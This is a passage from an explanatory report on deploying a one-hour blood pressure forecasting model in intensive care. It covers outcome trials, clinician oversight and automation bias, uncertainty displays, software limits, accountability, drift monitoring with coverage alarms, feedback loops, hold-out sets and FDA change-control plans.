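Randomised trials give firmer evidence that alerts can save lives. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested a system that looks for signs of concern in nurses' notes and charting. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software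 warned doctors when a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, though the confidence interval nearly included no effect.

These ward alert systems don't forecast a vital sign, and they may not need a very accurate score. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* describes a comparison of six warning scores at seven Connecticut hospitals, in which Epic's had one of the lowest AUCs, 0.808. The alerts bring a skilled person to the bedside of a patient who might otherwise go hours between checks, and that person can look for any problem and choose among many treatments. An HPI alarm, by contrast, warns an anaesthetist who is already watching the patient only that blood pressure may soon fall, and the usual response is a drug or fluid.

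The ward results support using a forecast to send someone to the bedside, but the benefit is likely to be smaller in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely, as they do in the operating room. The results don't support starting a vasopressor because low blood pressure is forecast.

### Trial evidence for authorised devices

Evidence about patient outcomes is rare across medical AI. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. For three devices, researchers had evaluated outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

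The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. Many AI devices measure something on a scan, and a large trial with deaths as the outcome would be a poor use of money for most of those. The case for a trial is much stronger when an alert leads to a drug that can injure the heart, but the FDA does not require a trial before it clears a predictive indicator.

### A staged trial plan

Researchers could test how the one-hour MAP forecaster from the earlier examples affects care, then blood pressure, then outcomes. Each stage would start only if the previous one had gone well. The numbers are examples, and an independent committee should agree on the real ones before the trial begins.

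| Stage | Comparison | Continue if | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, in one ICU | Forecast shown or hidden; staff use it only to decide on bedside checks | Staff check the patient within 10 minutes after 80% of alerts | Staff start drugs on the forecast alone, or a reassuring forecast delays care |
| Blood pressure, in several ICUs | Usual care; a treatment protocol with a delayed MAP alarm; the same protocol with the forecast | The forecast group has at least 30% less hypotension than the group with the same protocol and a MAP alarm | Hypotension falls by less than 30%, or patients get much more vasopressor or have more high blood pressure |
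| Outcomes, in many ICUs | The protocol with the forecast or with the delayed MAP alarm | The trial reaches its planned size | Deaths are probably higher with the forecast, or a worthwhile benefit has become very unlikely |

The 30% figure comes from PRETREAT, which adjusted its treatment plan until the plan reduced hypotension by at least that much, and only then began the main trial. This avoids spending years on a large trial in which the two groups have nearly the same blood pressure. The delayed MAP alarm is included because it performed almost as well as HPI in stored surgical data.

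At every stage, researchers should log each alert, when staff responded, what they gave and what happened to the patient's blood pressure. If a trial finds no benefit, researchers need these records to tell whether staff ignored the forecasts, the treatment didn't raise blood pressure or raising it didn't help patients. Researchers should also report vasopressor doses, fluid overload, abnormal heart rhythms and kidney injury, since these are likely ways for early treatment to do harm.

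Rules for stopping a trial early must account for repeated checks of the data, which make false alarms more likely. If a committee looks at the data five times and uses the usual 5% significance level each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists. It should therefore require stronger evidence at the early checks. The committee might stop the trial for harm when there is a 99% probability that deaths are higher with the forecast. It might stop for futility when there is less than a 5% chance that the forecast lowers the death rate by at least one percentage point. Stopping early for futility spares patients a useless treatment but leaves less information about rare harms.

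The outcome stage would be large. Suppose 25% of patients die within 90 days and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. If they randomise individual patients, they need about 6,300. But staff who have seen forecasts for some patients may treat the others differently too. Randomising whole ICUs avoids this, at a price. Patients in the same unit tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information, and the required number grows by a factor of

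1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per unit and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, and the trial needs about 18,700 patients in 94 units. Researchers can reduce that number by having each unit alternate between several months with the forecast and several months without it, in a random order, because they can then compare each unit with itself.

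## Clinician oversight and limits on the software

A trial of a forecast also tests how staff respond to it. The same software may help patients in a hospital where nurses have five minutes to check a patient after each alert and harm them in one where nurses have thirty seconds. A hospital therefore has to design the oversight before it shows forecasts to staff, and restrict the software wherever oversight would be too weak.

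### What oversight requires

FDA's device definitions leave the final decision with the clinician, and the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to assign oversight to trained people. For a blood pressure forecast, this means that:

- One named person on each shift answers each alert, usually the bedside nurse, and has a named doctor to call. If an alert goes to everyone, each person can assume that someone else will answer it.
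- That person has time to judge. Under the strictest alert rule in the earlier example, a 20-bed unit gets 135 alerts a day. At five minutes each, the checks take more than 11 hours of staff time.
- The screen gives access to the underlying signals, including the arterial waveform, the latest cuff reading and the current drug doses. Without them, staff have no way to question the forecast.
- Staff can ignore the forecast without asking permission. A hospital that judges nurses by how often they follow alerts has taken that authority away in practice.
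- Staff record what they found, what they did and why. Otherwise, nobody can later tell a false alarm from a fall in pressure that treatment prevented.

### How intensive care doctors handle treatment advice

In 2023, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* described how 24 ICU clinicians responded to dosing advice from the AI Clinician. Each clinician decided on fluids and vasopressors for four patients from stored records, with advice for three of them. The advice came as plain text, with an explanation of the patient's main features, or with a ranked list of alternatives. The researchers chose cases in which the AI Clinician disagreed with what doctors had usually done.

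Clinicians made the same choice as the software about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, regardless of how it was displayed, compared with 33% when they did not see it. Explanations made them rate the advice as more useful, but did not make them follow it noticeably more often.

Of the 24 clinicians, seven ignored the advice throughout, two accepted some part of it every time, and three either accepted or rejected it whole. The other twelve often took only part of it, for example by giving the fluid and delaying the vasopressor. This makes such software hard to test, because a study of the full recommendation provides little evidence about patients who receive only part of it. Eleven of the 24 also said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs.

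Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied the same kind of decision in a simulated ICU rather than over a video call. The 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read a chart and a working monitor, and could question a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for six patients with sepsis, saw the software's advice, and prescribed again. The researchers had written the advice and made it dangerous for two of the six patients. One dangerous recommendation was to give far more vasopressor to a patient with infected heart valves and high blood pressure.

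The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, but that figure includes doses they let go ahead while asking for a second opinion.

Suppose software makes 10,000 dose recommendations and 2% of them are unsafe. Doctors who performed as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulation would stop 166 of the 200 unsafe doses and let 34 through. They would also stop 2,842 safe doses, or about 17 for every unsafe dose they stopped. The real figures could be worse, because the simulation used extreme doses and put the doctors under no time pressure.

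Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the software's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, the monitor or the patient's chart. They seem to have caught the errors by recognising that a dose was strange, without investigating it. That should catch a gross overdose, but it would often miss a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient, such as half the norepinephrine for someone who still depends on it.

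### Explanations and wrong advice

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians notice a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 trial, which they followed up in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). In the 2023 trial, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A model without explanations raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and one with explanations raised it by 4.4.

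The trial also included a deliberately biased model, which lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, did little to help clinicians reject its errors.

More recent work on chatbots suggests that supporting evidence can make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions before and after seeing a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation and 34% when it did not. Doctors whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation and 92%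 when it did not. Citations seem to have made doctors more likely to trust both good and bad advice, though the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Many clinicians say they want to see a model's uncertainty. In *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, a survey about taking patients off dialysis, 128 of 171 ICU doctors (75%) wanted a percentage of certainty with each prediction. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also asked for some indication of confidence, and one doctor suggested confidence intervals. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that models should present their uncertainty, but says researchers still need to work out how best to communicate it.

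The measured effects are less encouraging:

- Nine doctors reviewed a model's outlines of spinal infection on scans for *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*. With uncertainty shown, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure shows whether they trusted the right outlines.
- Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased their trust, but also made them rely on the software too much and lowered their accuracy.
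- In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores beside a model's classifications of blood cells. They still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

A wrong forecast shown with high confidence may do more harm than one shown with no uncertainty figure, so a hospital should check calibration before displaying these figures.

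None of these experiments tested a prediction interval for a vital sign. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that good coverage may not lead to good decisions because an average coverage guarantee has no clear connection with what a particular decision-maker needs to know. A nurse who sees a forecast of 62 mmHg with an interval of 50 to 74 wants to know how likely hypotension is, and the interval does not give that probability.

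| Display | Example | Main weakness | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | MAP 62 mmHg, 95% interval 50 to 74 | Does not state the chance of a MAP below 65 | Not tested for vital signs |
| Probability | 69% chance of a MAP below 65 in an hour | Does not show how low MAP might fall | Related confidence scores increased over-reliance |
| Verbal label | Hypotension likely | One nurse may read "likely" as 55% and another as 90% | Not compared with numbers |
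| Withheld forecast | No forecast: arterial signal lost | Staff may take it as reassurance | Clinicians missed more treatments |

There is some evidence that a middling risk estimate can prompt staff to find out more. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in critical care to think aloud about complex sepsis cases. One doctor read that a patient was "as likely as not" to need a vasopressor, and decided to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response. This observation describes how doctors reasoned, but does not show that their decisions improved.

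The most sensible display to test for the one-hour blood pressure forecast is an interval drawn on the pressure trace, with the chance of falling below the patient's own target beside it. The two figures give different information, and a verbal label would add little.

### What clinicians do when the software withholds a prediction

The 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would without AI. It covered the same three causes of breathing failure, each with its own treatment. The 259 clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of those six patients, the software made at least one harmful prediction. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones.

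| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the message that a prediction was withheld to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in this group had first ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The test also favored the software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, while a real system would have to guess which predictions were wrong.

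A nurse could make the same mistake if a blood pressure forecast is left blank. The screen should show the reason for withholding the forecast and tell staff to keep checking the patient as often as before. Because a tick-box did not prevent the problem in this experiment, the maker needs to test the message in a simulation.

### Limits to build into the software

The strictest limit is that the software should not write orders or change an infusion. False readings and untested doses are two reasons for this limit. Another is that clinicians may become less able to detect and correct errors as automation increases, a concern raised in an ICU interview study cited in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. The drawback of the limit is slower dose adjustment.

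The screen should also show no suggested drug or dose beside a forecast. In one of the cases that Sivaraman and colleagues used, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. That group is small, so chance could explain the difference, but mentioning a treatment seemed to make doctors consider it, regardless of what the software said about it. Doctors can also shift their prescriptions towards a suggested dose. In the simulated ICU, they changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

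Some doctors would lose help they value. One in the 2023 study welcomed being given a specific fluid volume because it left one less decision to make. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* was happy for AI to list which patients to see first but did not trust it to choose drugs or doses. The current infusion rate should stay on the screen because staff need it to interpret the forecast.

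Staff should check the patient and the arterial line before treating a forecast fall in blood pressure. A busy unit may not have time for this check, and it could delay treatment the patient needs. This requirement should therefore apply only to treatment prompted by a forecast. If the measured pressure is already dangerously low, staff should treat it as they would without the software.

A maximum horizon stops staff from acting on forecasts that are too uncertain or too far ahead. Clinicians in the 2023 study did not want to commit to riskier treatments for four hours, and one described giving fluid and checking its effect within an hour or two. For blood pressure, a hospital might allow forecasts up to 60 minutes ahead, or less if its silent test found good coverage only at shorter horizons in patients whose pressure was falling. With this limit, staff would lose some early warnings that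 could help them arrange a scan or order blood. Longer forecasts could still be useful for planning if they appeared on a separate screen without alerts.

The software should also exclude patients whom its validation did not cover, such as children or patients on a balloon pump in the earlier example. It should exclude patients receiving only comfort care too, because an alert could prompt treatment that they or their families have declined. Many exclusions would affect the sickest patients, who might benefit most from a good forecast. The maker can remove an exclusion once it has tested the model on enough of the excluded patients.

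Staff need to see faults in the data. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven doctors and eight nurses about mock-up screens for a deterioration score. The participants wanted trends, information about the patient's situation, and colours that matched their existing record system. One doctor liked the idea of greying out old laboratory results. Another described a doctor who had sent home a patient with a normal oxygen level, not knowing that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. The study recorded preferences and experiences but did not measure whether any design improved care. Too many warnings would clutter the screen, so it should show only faults that could change the forecast.

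### Is a human check too weak under time pressure?

Clinicians may fail to catch the occasional mistakes of software that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Forecasting software that works well for weeks could build the same trust. An ICU nurse may also have less time than a radiologist, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure among the reasons that clinicians accept wrong suggestions.

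Training is the usual proposal for improving clinician oversight. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was older and included more doctors, so experience with the software may not explain the difference. Clinical knowledge also seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, in which the tool's explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, though they still had some. Training clinicians to use a vital-sign forecaster should include wrong forecasts that look plausible, since doctors already catch obvious errors.

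Fewer alerts would give staff more time for each one, but the software would miss more events. A clinician interviewed for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and chest surgery ICU, promised to look at every critical alert if such alerts came about once a week and proved reliable.

A written protocol can make the check depend less on how alert staff are at night. Doctors in the simulated ICU did not go back to the monitor or the chart after seeing unsafe advice, and a protocol could require them to. It might also tell the nurse to compare the arterial line reading with a cuff reading, look for bleeding and check the pumps. But staff do not always follow protocols, as the surgical trials of HPI found, and a long checklist would use up the time the protocol is meant to protect.

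A second reviewer could catch some of what the first one misses. If two doctors each let 17% of unsafe doses through and their mistakes were independent, only about 3% would get past both. In practice, the same screen can mislead both. Colleagues can also make things worse. In the simulation, the nurse, following a script, persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had planned to stop. The second reviewer should therefore examine the patient and decide on a plan before seeing the forecast.

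In the simulation, junior doctors wanted a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors may need access to senior advice to use some of these tools at all. An ICU could not provide a second reviewer for every alert, but it could require one before anyone starts a vasopressor because of a forecast.

These measures should make staff more likely to catch an error, but nobody has shown that they reliably protect patients from a wrong dose that looks plausible. Having a clinician present is a good reason to let a forecast prompt a bedside visit, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not to accept weaker evidence for software that recommends treatment.

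### Who answers for a forecast

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool. One is whether the maker, the hospital or the clinician is accountable for a failure, and the guide says they should ideally settle this before deployment. The guide also asks what decision the tool changes. That question has to come first, because nobody can fairly judge a nurse's response to an alert if the hospital never said what the response should be.

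A reasonable hospital policy would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The software's maker would be responsible for the accuracy it claims, for known faults and for warnings about misuse. The hospital would be responsible for the alert threshold, staffing, training and any local changes to the software. Clinicians would be responsible for making reasonable decisions given what they could see and the time they had. Courts may divide legal liability differently, and their approach varies between countries.

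Suppose a nurse gets an alert, examines the patient, finds nothing wrong and records why she is waiting to treat. If the patient's blood pressure falls half an hour later, that alone does not show that she made a mistake. If a nurse never reaches the bedside because she is answering six other alerts, the hospital should first examine its staffing and alert threshold.

If a forecast turns out to be wrong, the forecast alone does not justify a doctor's decision to follow it. If the software's intended-use statement rules out using forecasts to choose a drug, a doctor who starts norepinephrine because of a forecast alone is going beyond what the maker tested. The hospital would share the blame if it had encouraged this use. Hospital policy also has to protect doctors who decline to follow a forecast, because they may otherwise treat patients unnecessarily to avoid criticism.

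### From forecast to recorded decision

A woman with sepsis is in intensive care after bowel surgery. At 02:10 her mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 70 mmHg on a steady dose of norepinephrine, and her target is at least 65. The software forecasts a MAP of 62 at 03:10, with a 95% interval of 50 to 74, and estimates a 75% chance that her MAP will fall below 65 for at least a minute before then. It alerts her nurse but does not suggest a treatment.

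The nurse reaches the bed at 02:12. The arterial waveform looks normal, the sensor is at the right height, and a cuff gives a MAP of 69, so the line is probably reading correctly. The pumps are running. Then the nurse sees that the surgical drain has collected 400 ml of blood since midnight. Nobody has charted this yet, so the software could not have used it.

The doctor on call arrives at 02:20. An ultrasound suggests the heart is underfilled, and a blood test shows haemoglobin has dropped sharply. The doctor calls the surgeon and orders a transfusion. More norepinephrine might hold the pressure up for a while and make the bleeding harder to notice, so the doctor leaves the dose unchanged, with an instruction to increase it if the measured MAP falls below 65.

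The nurse and doctor complete the record together:

In one example, the software issued an alert at 02:10. It forecast a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 62 mmHg at 03:10, with a 95% interval of 50 to 74, and a 75% chance of at least one minute below 65. A nurse reached the bedside at 02:12 and found that the MAP was 70 on the arterial line and 69 on the cuff, the pumps were working, and the drain held 400 ml of blood. A doctor arrived at 02:20, and the ultrasound and haemoglobin results were consistent with bleeding. The team called the surgeon at 02:28, started a transfusion at 02:35 and left norepinephrine unchanged. The forecast prompted the bedside check, but the team based treatment on the drain, scan and blood test. At 03:10 the MAP was 67, and its lowest value since the alert was 66. The alert should not be classified as false, because the patient was treated before the forecast time.

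## Monitoring, updating and switching off

Passing every test before launch shows that a forecasting model works with the patients, monitors and treatments of that time. Because all of these change, a hospital has to keep checking the forecasts, know how the maker may update the model, and decide in advance when to turn it off.

### A sepsis alert in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts after nurses said there were too many. The university's first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day.

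| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Two weeks after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than half, but the total number of alerts was only 9% above its earlier level because the hospitals had far fewer patients. A hospital that tracked only the total would probably have missed the change. Tracking alerts per patient could have revealed it before nurses had to complain.

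Accounts of the cause differ. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that turned the model off. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that the hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left sicker patients on average. The case is good evidence that alerts rose suddenly, but weak evidence that the model became less accurate. Pausing it could be right whether or not accuracy fell, since nurses can't use alerts they have no time to answer.

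A model's performance doesn't always drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* monitored a blood culture prediction model for a year from October 2021. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, yet the model's accuracy and calibration stayed within their control limits throughout.

### What to track

The table gives a possible plan for the one-hour blood pressure forecaster. Each owner should be a named person with a deputy.

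| Measure | What to record | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input faults | Late, missing or frozen signals; changed units | Clinical IT lead | Automatic and continuous, with a weekly summary |
| Coverage | Misses above and below the interval | Data analyst | Weekly |
| Calibration by patient group | Forecast and observed event rates by age, sensor and vasopressor use | Data analyst | Monthly, or quarterly for small groups |
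| Alerts per patient-day | Alerts divided by occupied bed-days | ICU nurse manager | Weekly |
| Responses | Time to the bedside check, findings and unanswered alerts | ICU nurse manager | Weekly |
| Treatments given | Drugs and fluids after an alert, and the reason for each | ICU pharmacist | Monthly |
| Harms | Delayed treatment, high blood pressure, abnormal heart rhythms, kidney injury | Patient safety lead | Each serious event the same day; totals monthly |

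Bedside staff often learn of changes first. Finlayson and colleagues recommend giving clinicians an easy way to report doubts about a model and telling them what happened after they reported. They also want the IT department to warn the committee before any change to the systems that supply the model's data.

The silent test gives only a rough baseline for the number of alerts. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that a live alert can change a patient's care, which changes later readings and therefore later alerts. The hospital should set a new baseline during the first weeks of use.

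Software can also check whether the mix of patients has changed. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a monitoring system that compares each new batch of patients with earlier ones. In a test with data from two hospitals, it flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. But a full 20-bed unit with four-day stays takes about 14 weeks to admit 500 patients. The system also checks only the inputs, so it can't detect when the same readings begin to lead to different outcomes.

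### A coverage alarm for 95% intervals

Suppose the hospital checks 2,000 forecasts a week, or about one per bed every 100 minutes in a 20-bed unit. If the 95% intervals are calibrated, about 100 will miss. For independent forecasts, the standard deviation of that count is

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 9.7.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its expected value. Here the limit is about 129 misses, a miss rate of 6.5%. A calibrated model would exceed this limit by chance less than once in ten years.

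Forecasts for the same patient are not independent, however. One patient with wildly swinging blood pressure can produce dozens of misses in a night. The formula for trials that randomise whole ICUs applies here too. If the 2,000 forecasts come from 40 patients with 50 each, and misses within a patient have a correlation of 0.18, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.18, or about 10. The forecasts then carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the limit for the miss rate is

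0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.096.

The alarm should therefore sound at 192 misses, a miss rate of about 9.6%. With so few effective forecasts, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about 31. The limit of 129 is less than one standard deviation above the expected 100, so a hospital that kept it would get a false alarm about one week in six even with a perfectly calibrated model. With eight or nine false alarms a year, the analyst might well stop investigating them.

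The higher limit of 9.6% can take weeks to detect a moderate fault. If the true miss rate rose to 8%, a single week's figure would exceed the limit only about one time in five. Pooling four weeks of mostly different patients lowers the limit to 7.3%, and a true miss rate of 8% would then trigger the alarm about three times in four.

Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of each week's miss rate minus an allowance and never lets the total fall below zero. If the allowance is 6.5% and the alarm threshold is 5 percentage points, a steady miss rate of 8% adds 1.5 points a week and sets off the alarm in the fourth week.

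A hospital can estimate its own effective number of forecasts by resampling whole patients from the silent test. It should also track the width of the intervals, because software that uses adaptive conformal inference can keep coverage near 95% by making them uselessly wide, which would not trigger a coverage alarm.

### When a prevented event looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model issues 100 alerts and correctly predicts a 60% chance of hypotension for each patient. With no early response, 60 of them would become hypotensive. But nurses go to the bedside, find bleeding or an empty drug pump, and prevent 40 of the 60 events. Hypotension then follows only 20 of the 100 alerts, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold even though its predictions were correct.

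If the maker retrains the model on these records, the new version learns that such readings carry a 20% risk. That is below the alert threshold of 40%, so it raises no alert. Nurses no longer come early, and the share of these patients who become hypotensive returns to 60%.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated how feedback loops affect monitoring in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They used a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital and made its predictions worse from the 500th patient onwards. A monitoring method that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

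The simplest remedy is to record what staff did after each alert and evaluate the model on the patients they did not treat. This withholds no alerts, and its main drawback is more charting. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can work for some measures, under assumptions about how staff choose whom to treat, but in intensive care the record may not contain their reasons. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that untreated patients who received a score are not an adequate substitute for patients who never received one.

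**Causal adjustment.** Analysts can give untreated patients extra weight so that they stand in for similar patients who were treated. If staff leave one in five patients of a certain kind untreated, each of those counts five times. This method also avoids withholding alerts from patients, but it needs a complete record of the reasons for treatment, and it fails if staff treat everyone. Feng and colleagues note that staff are more likely to treat everyone as the model gets more accurate. Their most sensitive method checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any group of patients, given the treatment they received, instead of using weights. It still assumes that the record contains the reasons for treatment. If that assumption is wrong, the adjustment could hide a failing model, which would harm patients.

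A hold-out set is a group of patients whose forecasts the software records but does not show. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose these patients. Choosing them at random gives the most representative data, but a doctor then has to treat some patients without information available for others. Choosing whole units or hospitals avoids this, but patients' care then depends on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may do worse for everyone else.

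Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, because a model that cannot be safely retrained gets worse for the whole population. They accept that a hold-out may be unjustifiable, even with consent, if going without a score could harm patients.

For blood pressure forecasts in intensive care, a hold-out is easier to defend now because no trial has shown that acting on the forecasts saves lives, and the ordinary alarms still protect patients whose forecasts are hidden. A unit could hide its forecasts for one randomly chosen week in eight, with approval from an ethics committee, since many ICU patients are too ill to consent. At 35 admissions a week, this would supply about 230 patients a year, enough for a rough check of calibration but probably too few to retrain a large model. For retraining, the maker would have to combine data from several hospitals. If a trial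 later showed that the forecasts prevent deaths, the hold-out would have to end.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new submission to FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows FDA to review specified changes in advance, as part of the original submission or a later one. The plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025:

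- a description of each planned change and the performance that the new version must reach
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

The maker does not need a new submission for a change that is in the plan if it follows the protocol. It probably does need one if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety. FDA also recommends labelling that describes the plan and any update that affects how people use the device.

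One of the agency's hypothetical examples is ICU software that sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The software's plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin 3 percentage points, the maker would have to show statistically that the new sensitivity is above 87%. In a second version, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot claim this ability under the plan, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

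This kind of test could mislead if the maker runs it on records from units where alerts led to treatment, because those records count each prevented event as a non-event. An updated version that no longer alerts before preventable events will have fewer "false alarms" on these records, and its sensitivity will look unchanged because the calculation includes only the events that still happened. The update would pass, and patients would lose useful warnings. A plan for updating a vital sign forecaster should therefore require a test on hold-out or silent data.

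For the one-hour forecaster, a plan could reasonably allow new interval widths for each hospital and retraining with the same inputs. The acceptance criteria should include interval coverage, even though FDA's requirements for this type of device don't include it. Forecasting further ahead, adding a new group of patients or suggesting a drug dose should require a new submission.

The EU has no equivalent pathway. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the AI Act lets makers avoid a new assessment for some changes by documenting them in advance, but it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment.

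### Rules for tracking real-world performance

US policy on monitoring after launch is still mostly advice. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers "have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The head of the agency's device centre has since said it plans to finalise the guidance, MedTech Dive reports. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

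The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked makers and hospitals what they measure, what triggers further review and how they respond when performance falls. The agency stressed that it was not proposing policy. A January 2026 review, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found that US and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment for monitoring.

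Hospitals can report to incident databases that a device injured a patient, but a slow fall in coverage is not an adverse event, so it would not be recorded there. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which concluded that the FDA's database was insufficient for assessing their safety.

On 3 December 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the FDA to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI was already looking for hospitals to help it develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's representative Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

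### When to switch the forecasts off

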